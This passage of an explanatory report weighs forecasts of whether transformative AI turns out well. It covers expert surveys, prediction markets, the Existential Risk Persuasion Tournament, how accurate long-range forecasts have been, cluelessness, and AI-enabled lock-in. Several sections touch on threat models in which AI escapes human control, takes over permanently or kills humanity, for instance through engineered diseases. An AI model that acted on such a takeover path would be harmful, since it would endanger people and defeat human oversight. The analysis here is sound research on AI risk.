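If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Developing economies would grow at close to 6%, about as fast as in the 2000s. Some participants feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer countries of their usual way out of poverty.

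Forecasters doubted that any of this would make people more satisfied with their lives. The world average for life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and it has barely moved in over a decade. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, and none exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. Participants pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had shifted the average much. If these forecasts are right, a forecaster who defines a good outcome by health and income will give it a much higher probability than one who defines it by how people rate their lives.

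A rough calculation shows how close the balance can be. Rapid progress raises the median risk of catastrophe by 2100 by 8 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, so the added risk is worth at least 64 million expected deaths. Meanwhile, 1.15 million fewer deaths a year from the three diseases would come to about 58 million over 50 years. Longer lives in general could tip the balance one way, and the loss of future generations could tip it the other. (Medians from separate questions don't necessarily describe any one expert, so this is only an illustration.)

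### Odds on the five worlds

Markets and forecasting platforms offer odds on complete outcomes. Three of them use Aaronson and Barak's five worlds: Metaculus, a market on Manifold that copies the Metaculus question, and an older Manifold market, *Which AI future will we get?*. Their odds on the dates shown were:

| World | Metaculus, 4 July 2025 (230 forecasters) | Manifold, 15 December 2025 (77 traders) | *Which AI future will we get?*, 25 May 2025 (69 traders) |
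|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| The two good worlds together | 47% | 74% | 55% |
| The two bad worlds together | 41% | 16% | 39% |

All three give the good worlds a higher probability than the bad ones, by margins ranging from 6 points to 58. The two Manifold markets use the same categories, but one put the chance of Paperclipalypse, in which humanity dies out, more than four times as high as the other. Some of the difference could reflect news between May and December. The markets also have so few traders that one enthusiastic trader could noticeably shift the probabilities.

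In an ordinary market, traders would close such a gap by betting on both sides. If both prices had been available on the same day, a trader could have bought "yes" on Paperclipalypse for 7 cents in one market and "no" for 70 cents in the other, paying 77 cents for a bet that returns a dollar whatever happens. The profit would be about 30%, but both markets run until 2150, so the return is roughly 0.2% a year in play money. And no one could collect if humanity went extinct. One trader noticed the duplicate market and pointed out the opportunity for arbitrage in 120 years' time.

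Prices like these are closer to a poll of interested people than to prices in a market with money at stake, as the creator of *Which AI future will we get?* more or less says. The traders may also disagree about what the categories mean. One asked whether a world war that stopped anyone from building superintelligence would count as AI-Fizzle, so two people who both expected such a war could bet on different outcomes.

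### Why the answers differ

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098, although the two events sound nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

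AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the extinction figures by noting that four differently worded questions got similar answers in 2023, three with a median of 5% and one with 10%. That is good evidence that the typical researcher doesn't consider the risk negligible, but weaker evidence for any exact number. A commenter on Manifold says the 10% median came from the question about humans losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so consistent answers wouldn't give it a higher probability than all the ways combined.

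Even forecasts with the same probability can refer to different events. The AI Impacts median is 10%, and so is LEAP's median for a catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress. Only LEAP's definition covers a disaster that killed 15% of humanity and from which the rest recovered, while a permanent takeover by AI systems that killed no one would meet only the AI Impacts definition.

The time horizon also matters. AI Impacts sets no deadline for its five-step question, whereas the LEAP question about positive impact covers only 20 years and one country. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which experts answer in several rounds, covers just the five years to 2030, but its estimates are still high. Its 272 participants judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if the world carried on as usual. Even with practical countermeasures,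 they gave more than 10% to five risks, including cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of power. The estimates are high partly because losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, and unemployment could cause losses on that scale without a single dramatic event.

Who answers can matter more than the question's wording or time horizon. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University nearly the same extinction question as the 2023 survey of researchers. The audience's average answer before the event began was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried about it than most, but the slight difference in the question and the gap of more than two years may also have contributed.

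Interviews with AI company staff have a similar sampling problem. In a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented among them.

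Surveys of the general public can also differ widely. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years. In LEAP, the share was almost the same among experts (57.5%) but much higher among the public (42.0%). This 25-point gap between the two public samples is larger than most of the differences between experts and the public that LEAP reports.

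### Using the figures

These surveys are most reliable for comparing answers to the same question. LEAP can show that the same people expect AI to have a somewhat larger impact than they did nine months earlier, and that they see rapid progress as more dangerous than slow progress. Neither finding requires their probabilities to be accurate. The surveys also show that people can expect AI to do more good than harm without thinking it is safe.

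These forecasts can't establish the actual probability of a catastrophe. Nobody calculated the 10% from past cases, and averaging it with results from LEAP, Harvard and Manifold would mix different events, deadlines and populations. Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence unless they reached their views independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their narrow range isn't evidence that the true figure is near 10%.

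Someone without their own estimate could use a survey result as a prior, but the choice between median and mean matters a great deal. After seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe, a forecaster who started from the 2024 median of 10% should move to 25%, while one who started from the mean of 18.3% should move to 40%. Both priors summarise the same answers to the same question, and nothing in the survey determines which is the better starting point.

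## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Some forecasts made decades ahead have been accurate, but few people have scored such forecasts carefully, and the most accurate ones concern subjects that change slowly. The evidence on long-range accuracy consists mostly of old predictions about technology, a small set of expert forecasts about world politics, and a tournament on existential risk whose earliest questions resolved by 2025. Nobody has a track record of forecasting anything like the outcome of transformative AI.

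### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019 Muehlhauser reviewed for Open Philanthropy how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been, because it wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts when making grants. The ideal study would test several methods on many new forecasts, but the results would take a decade or more. He looked for old forecasts instead and learned very little from them.

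Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. One 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count as high-IQ if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

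Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline for comparison either, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever checked the forecasts later, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Where one method beat another, the studies weren't designed to show why. He also doubted that he could learn much from the results about Open Philanthropy's own forecasts, which concern different questions and come from people who have often had calibration training.

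He commissioned a new study of old forecasts. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in a particular year, which produced some odd verdicts, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

### Science fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky thought a simpler exercise could still be informative. He asked Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them avoided the usual mistake of studying people who became famous for a lucky guess. In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of the writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

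The table shows figures from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / incorrect / ambiguous | 23 / 29 / 14 | 129 / 148 / 48 | 19 / 41 / 7 |
| Correct, all predictions | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Correct, what technology could do | 73% | 51% | 41% |
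| Correct, difficult predictions | 48% | 58% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983.

In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein to be not great but not terrible. Karnofsky is a little more favourable. He points out that the three wrote casually, without weighing evidence or giving probabilities, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff spent thousands of hours on their reports about transformative AI. He argues that people should take those reports seriously even if they are only as reliable as Asimov's guesses. Karnofsky had already argued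 publicly that advanced AI could make this the most important century, so he had a stake in the answer. The programmer Dan Luu, who has also reviewed futurists' predictions, judges their record much more harshly.

The scoring leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Arb rated difficulty from 1 to 5, but its scorers had to guess decades later how surprising each prediction would have seemed at the time. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Across all three writers, 44% of the predictions with a clear verdict were correct, but counting all the ambiguous ones as wrong would lower that to 37%, and counting them all as right would raise it to 52%.

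In Karnofsky's figures, 110 of 216 predictions about what technology would be able to do were correct (51%), compared with 61 of 173 predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture (35%). All three writers did worse on the second group. This may simply be because social effects are harder to put into a checkable sentence. Still, a forecast of whether AI will be good for humanity is much more like the predictions in the second group.

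Professional futurists have a similar record. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate.

Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener meant their forecasts with 90% to 95% confidence. If they had put 90% on each one and been right 45% of the time, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Karnofsky replies that people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that often come true. That is a fair defence of futurism in general, but it helps less with a probability of catastrophe, where people want to know the number itself.

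### Expert forecasts after 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues had better material, because their forecasters gave probabilities in 1988 and 1997 on questions with clear answers. They wanted to avoid questions that were hopeless, such as who would be US president in 25 years, or trivial, such as whether Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build nuclear weapons. So they asked about national borders and the list of countries that openly have nuclear weapons, both of which change slowly. They counted people as experts on a topic if those people had postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and considered the topic central to their professional identity.

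Experts beat generalists at forecasting on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply by Tetlock and his co-authors to critics, compares how many real cases each group caught with how many false alarms it raised, at every probability threshold. On nuclear weapons, the experts did better at every threshold and over all the forecast periods. On borders, which group did better depended on the threshold. Accuracy fell over time on both topics, but faster on borders.

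*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023) points out that more than half of the questions were about borders. It suggests that nuclear proliferation, by contrast, is so technical that even a well-informed newspaper reader will miss important clues. With AI, experts may well have an advantage in judging what a system will be able to do, but predicting whether governments will respond sensibly is more like predicting whether two countries will fight over a border.

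Beating generalists is also a modest achievement. In Tetlock's earlier work on shorter-range forecasts of changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, experts struggled to beat a rule that extrapolated past frequencies.

The experts' advantage also depended on which rare events happened. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A group can therefore look more accurate for 25 years partly because a catastrophe it considered unlikely didn't happen. The same problem makes it difficult to judge forecasts of AI catastrophe by their record so far.

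Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study's samples were small, its probability scale was flawed, and the forecasters had little time to think. Nobody designed the original project to test for skill at 25 years, because few people expected to find any.

They also examined how forecasters should extend a risk over longer periods. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *T* periods is

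*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% annual chance of nuclear war compounds to a 63.4% chance over a century, but someone might wrongly add the annual figures to get 100% or average them to get 1%. People tend to underestimate how quickly risks accumulate, so two forecasters who agree about next year can give very different figures for 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to see whether people who disagreed about humanity's future could persuade each other. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* had advertised it as a way to team superforecasters up with specialists in AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war.

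Over the tournament's four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and their written reasons for them. They could win prizes for good explanations. For questions running beyond 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, since nobody could check the real answers in time.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians. A catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

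| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

By 2100 the experts saw nearly six times as much risk of catastrophe as the superforecasters did, and about eight times as much risk of extinction. The formula for accumulating risk gives another way to read these numbers. The experts' medians imply an annual risk of catastrophe of about 0.24% between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.15% between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' annual figure also falls, from 0.036% to 0.028%. Perhaps both groups thought that the danger would be greatest when advanced AI was new. They may also have stretched a medium-term guess too little to cover another 50 years. (Since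 these are medians, the calculation is only approximate.)

Part of the disagreement, but not most of it, was about whether advanced AI would arrive at all. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters who answered then gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 1%. Without the assumption, the same people had given a median chance of AI-caused extinction of 0.225%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

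The remaining disagreement was largely about whether AI could and would kill everyone. Doubters argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and that humans would fight back. Those who were more worried replied that AI would have many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. The two sides also disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems over to AI because it was more efficient, or hold back because it was dangerous.

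In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They say this would be puzzling if people were methodically updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little prospect of an embarrassing result. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

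Participants also had more ordinary explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. He typically waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. Dropout may also have mattered, since 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end, according to a reader of the results.

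The very small probabilities need extra caution. In a related survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but nobody has measured how much less. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range figures are closer to an opinion poll than to forecasts. That criticism is too broad for questions that will resolve in 2030 or 2050, but it is harder to dismiss for a figure like 0.0001%.

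### How the tournament's first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Three of these results were on benchmark tests, and one was at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

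| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, but both groups overestimated another technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was that these machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

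Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that it beat the no-change assumption, and none that it beat the trend assumption.

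These rules scored well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change is accurate only while little changes, and it would give AI no chance of being transformative. Its good score on these questions therefore isn't a reason to use it to forecast the long-run outcome of transformative AI.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025

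The tournament's participants made their forecasts just before ChatGPT appeared, so one might expect later forecasters to have done better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of its organiser, AI Digest. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

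| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
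| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, though some participants had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record to about 24%. The forecasts of AI's real-world effects were worse. Participants expected barely half the revenue that AI companies achieved and about three times as much public concern as there was. Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The result fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-Bench Verified, but only 58% for revenue.

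The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so that question had no answer.

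Like the science fiction writers, forecasters predicted the technology's capabilities more accurately than its effects. Epoch AI attributes this to forecasters having better data on benchmarks than on social effects. If that is right, collecting more data on social effects would improve forecasts of them.

### Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run view to trust?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and long-run views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to find a relationship, because if the people who were best at predicting 2024 also shared a view about 2100, that would be a reason to give their view more weight.

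This could mean that short-run skill is irrelevant to the long run, but the test would probably have missed a real connection. Scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation with them. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounts for only a tenth of the variation, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction. Several questions were also about closely related AI benchmarks, so the full set provides less information than 38 independent questions would.

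The choice of questions is an even bigger problem. The participants most and least worried about AI disagreed sharply about extinction but gave similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the results on those indicators are little help in judging which group is right. Likewise, people in Epoch AI's survey who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Finding near-term questions on which the groups disagree takes separate work.

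The AI benchmarks in the tournament were an exception, because the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but only if the results were independent. They clearly weren't, since faster progress in language models would raise all the scores together, so the true ratio could be closer to 3 or 4.

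Even a strong result of this kind would mainly show that the superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI progress. If they accepted that AGI will arrive by 2070, their own conditional estimate would still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. The experts' median estimate on the same assumption was 6%, and we can't tell from benchmark scores which estimate is closer to the truth.

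The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The 2030 results will let researchers compare, for the first time, forecasters' accuracy over about eight years with their views on existential risk, but will cover only the first tenth of the period from 2022 to 2100.

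## Are some limits on prediction impossible to remove?

Practice, better data and longer track records should make forecasters more accurate, but they can't remove every obstacle to predicting how transformative AI turns out. Nobody has frequency data for such an event, and its outcome depends on choices people haven't made yet. Some critics conclude that no probability of an AI catastrophe is worth using, but that claim is much stronger and harder to defend.

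### Small causes with large effects

The philosopher Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that in some complex systems, tiny differences at the start produce enormous ones later. Suppose an error in measuring the present doubles every year. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only about ten years, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If societies behave like this in the respects that matter, no realistic improvement in data would let anyone forecast across centuries.

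How much small accidents limit prediction depends on the question. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Nobody can name the US president of 2100 either, but the size of the world's population then probably depends less on small accidents. The outcome of transformative AI could be like either. If a handful of people in one company or government make the decisive choices, small accidents could matter a great deal.

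In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used a related idea against consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out his argument in steps. Actions that affect which people will exist usually have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important actions are of this kind, and many trivial actions lead to them. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

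*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who goes on to do different things and have different descendants.

The number of people affected grows with each generation, so these effects don't fade with time. They also don't reliably cancel out. If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the average gap between heads and tails is about 80, and it grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The good and bad effects of helping the old lady are similarly unlikely to balance so closely that her safe crossing determines whether helping her did more good than harm.

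Greaves accepts all this but denies that it should change anyone's decision. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it's equally plausible that not helping her would. We should give the two possibilities equal probability, so they cancel out when we compare expected values, and we can decide based on the foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and considers it harmless.

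Her reply relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle because its results depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red is a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if you list ten colours. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right even if nobody has stated it precisely, since medical researchers routinely rely on one when they interpret trials. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, Mason (2004) concedes that we can't defend the principle independently but argues that we would have to give up practical rationality without it.

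Another reply relies on statistics. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even though we can't predict most of the consequences of any one act. Forecasters can use the same idea. An insurer can predict roughly how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and someone forecasting whether humanity survives likewise doesn't have to trace the effects of every delayed pedestrian.

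### When strong reasons point both ways

Greaves thinks "complex" cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when three conditions hold:

- There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of another.
- There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. The charity has good data on the deaths it prevents. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These indirect effects could outweigh the direct benefit.

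Greaves doesn't discuss AI, but decisions about it fit her three conditions well. Suppose a government could delay transformative AI by five years. The delay would give researchers more time to understand AI systems and give society more time to adapt. But it could also let less careful developers catch up, and people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. The LEAP experts likewise expect rapid progress both to raise the risk of catastrophe and to lengthen lives.

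The reasons here don't cancel as they do in the old lady's case, where every story has an equally plausible opposite. The danger from a careless rival and the benefit of more safety research are different kinds of reasons, so a forecaster has to estimate the size of both. She can't default to 50%, because, as Greaves notes, no plausible principle requires equal probabilities whenever the arguments for and against a claim are inconclusive.

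One possible response is to hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a safety policy is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, and a minister thinks that the evidence allows anything from 1% to 20%. Some probabilities in her set favour the policy and others oppose it. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

- On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless another is better according to every probability in the set, so the minister may adopt the policy or reject it.
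- On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no probability in the set favours another, so both choices are wrong.
- On a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible.

Greaves finds the third rule the most promising explanation of why people feel so uncomfortable in these situations. The other two rules give both options the same status, so the minister could choose by tossing a coin.

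Greaves also doubts that the problem goes very deep. Choosing a degree, having children and going to war all involve conflicting reasons with no agreed way of weighing them, yet most people decide without feeling paralysed. Perhaps a rational person simply settles on a probability and acts on it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

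Complex cluelessness is a good reason to doubt that the evidence about AI determines one correct probability, but some probabilities are still more reasonable than others. Even though the minister can't choose between 1% and 20%, she can reject 0.0001% and 99%.

### How quickly effects fade

Even a predictable difference may not last. Tarsney treats this as a challenge to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on our effects on the far future. He imagines an action that makes a better state of the world, such as the survival of civilisation, slightly more likely. Later events, which he calls "exogenous nullifying events", can cancel the difference the action made. A civilisation saved today might destroy itself in 50,000 years, or another intelligent species might have replaced it if it had died out.

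If such events occur at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). In the simpler of his two models, where humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the action is

EV = *p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is how much the action raises the probability of the better state and *v* is how much better that state is per year. The integral adds up all the years until the planet becomes uninhabitable. In the other model, humanity settles other star systems, so the value at stake each year grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney starts the clock 1,000 years from now, when he thinks we can no longer predict anything beyond broad trends.

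The table shows the probability that a difference survives.

| Nullifying events per year (*r*) | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | Almost zero |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Tarsney is reasonably confident that *r* is below 0.01, but sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰. To see how much this uncertainty matters, he compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how much the money could reduce extinction risk, preventing extinction does more expected good if humanity settles space and *r* is below about 0.000135. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* has to be below about 0.000000012, which he considers extremely demanding.

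Being unsure about *r* makes distant effects matter more than an average rate would suggest. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.00001. The chance that a difference lasts 10,000 years is then the average of 0.005% and 90%, or about 45%. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.6%. Tarsney finds that preventing extinction has the higher expected value even if favourable assumptions have only a small probability of being true. But this result may depend on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits, which he is uneasy about relying on.

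His model measures how long our influence lasts, which isn't the same as how far ahead we can predict. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year and nothing could replace it, our present efforts would make almost no difference after 10,000 years. Yet a forecaster could be 99.995% sure that humanity would be extinct by then. Our influence also fades much less over the periods most AI forecasts cover. At the same rate, about 93% of differences made in 2026 would survive until 2100.

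Tarsney attributes the difficulty to our lack of knowledge, not a lack of power. Someone who knew the objective chances of every possible consequence could write a book of instructions for setting civilisation on a better path, with enough new scientific discoveries in it to persuade powerful people to follow it. In that sense the limit is in what the forecaster knows, but no actual forecaster could come close to removing it.

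### Could AI make the future easier to predict?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could make some features of society last far longer than any have so far. In Tarsney's terms, advanced AI could lower *r*. The paper defines lock-in by a sharp drop in uncertainty about a feature's long-run future, not by whether anyone could still change it.

Past regimes fell for reasons that might no longer apply. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Human rulers die and their successors have other ideas, but AI systems don't age. Soldiers and officials can turn against a government, but AI systems that reliably shared its goals would not.

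A regime could also store its goals digitally without gradually corrupting them. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. AI systems might still change their goals as they learned about new situations. To prevent this, an institution could restart an earlier version of a system and have it judge any important decision, or take a majority vote among systems with different experiences.

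Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They are more confident about millions of years than trillions, partly because aliens might interfere. They argue that this is feasible but don't try to show that anyone would build such an institution. Their conclusion assumes that people learn to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Karnofsky relies on lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important, and he names it as one of the argument's weakest points in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*.

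Even if they are right, lock-in would help people who forecast after it much more than people who forecast before it. Suppose five states are equally likely to become locked in, and each has a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Once people know which state it is, they can predict with 90% confidence that it will last that long. Someone who has to pick one of the five beforehand has only an 18% chance of being right.

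The period before lock-in might also be unusually hard to predict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI that thinks much faster than humans to speed up technological change and the social processes that lead to wars, so people could live through much more turmoil in a single year. They think this turmoil could give rulers a reason to seek stability. For a forecaster in 2026, the possibility of lock-in makes the next few decades more important, but no easier to forecast.

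### What could justify a probability?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor warn that numbers can make speculation look like science. They consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

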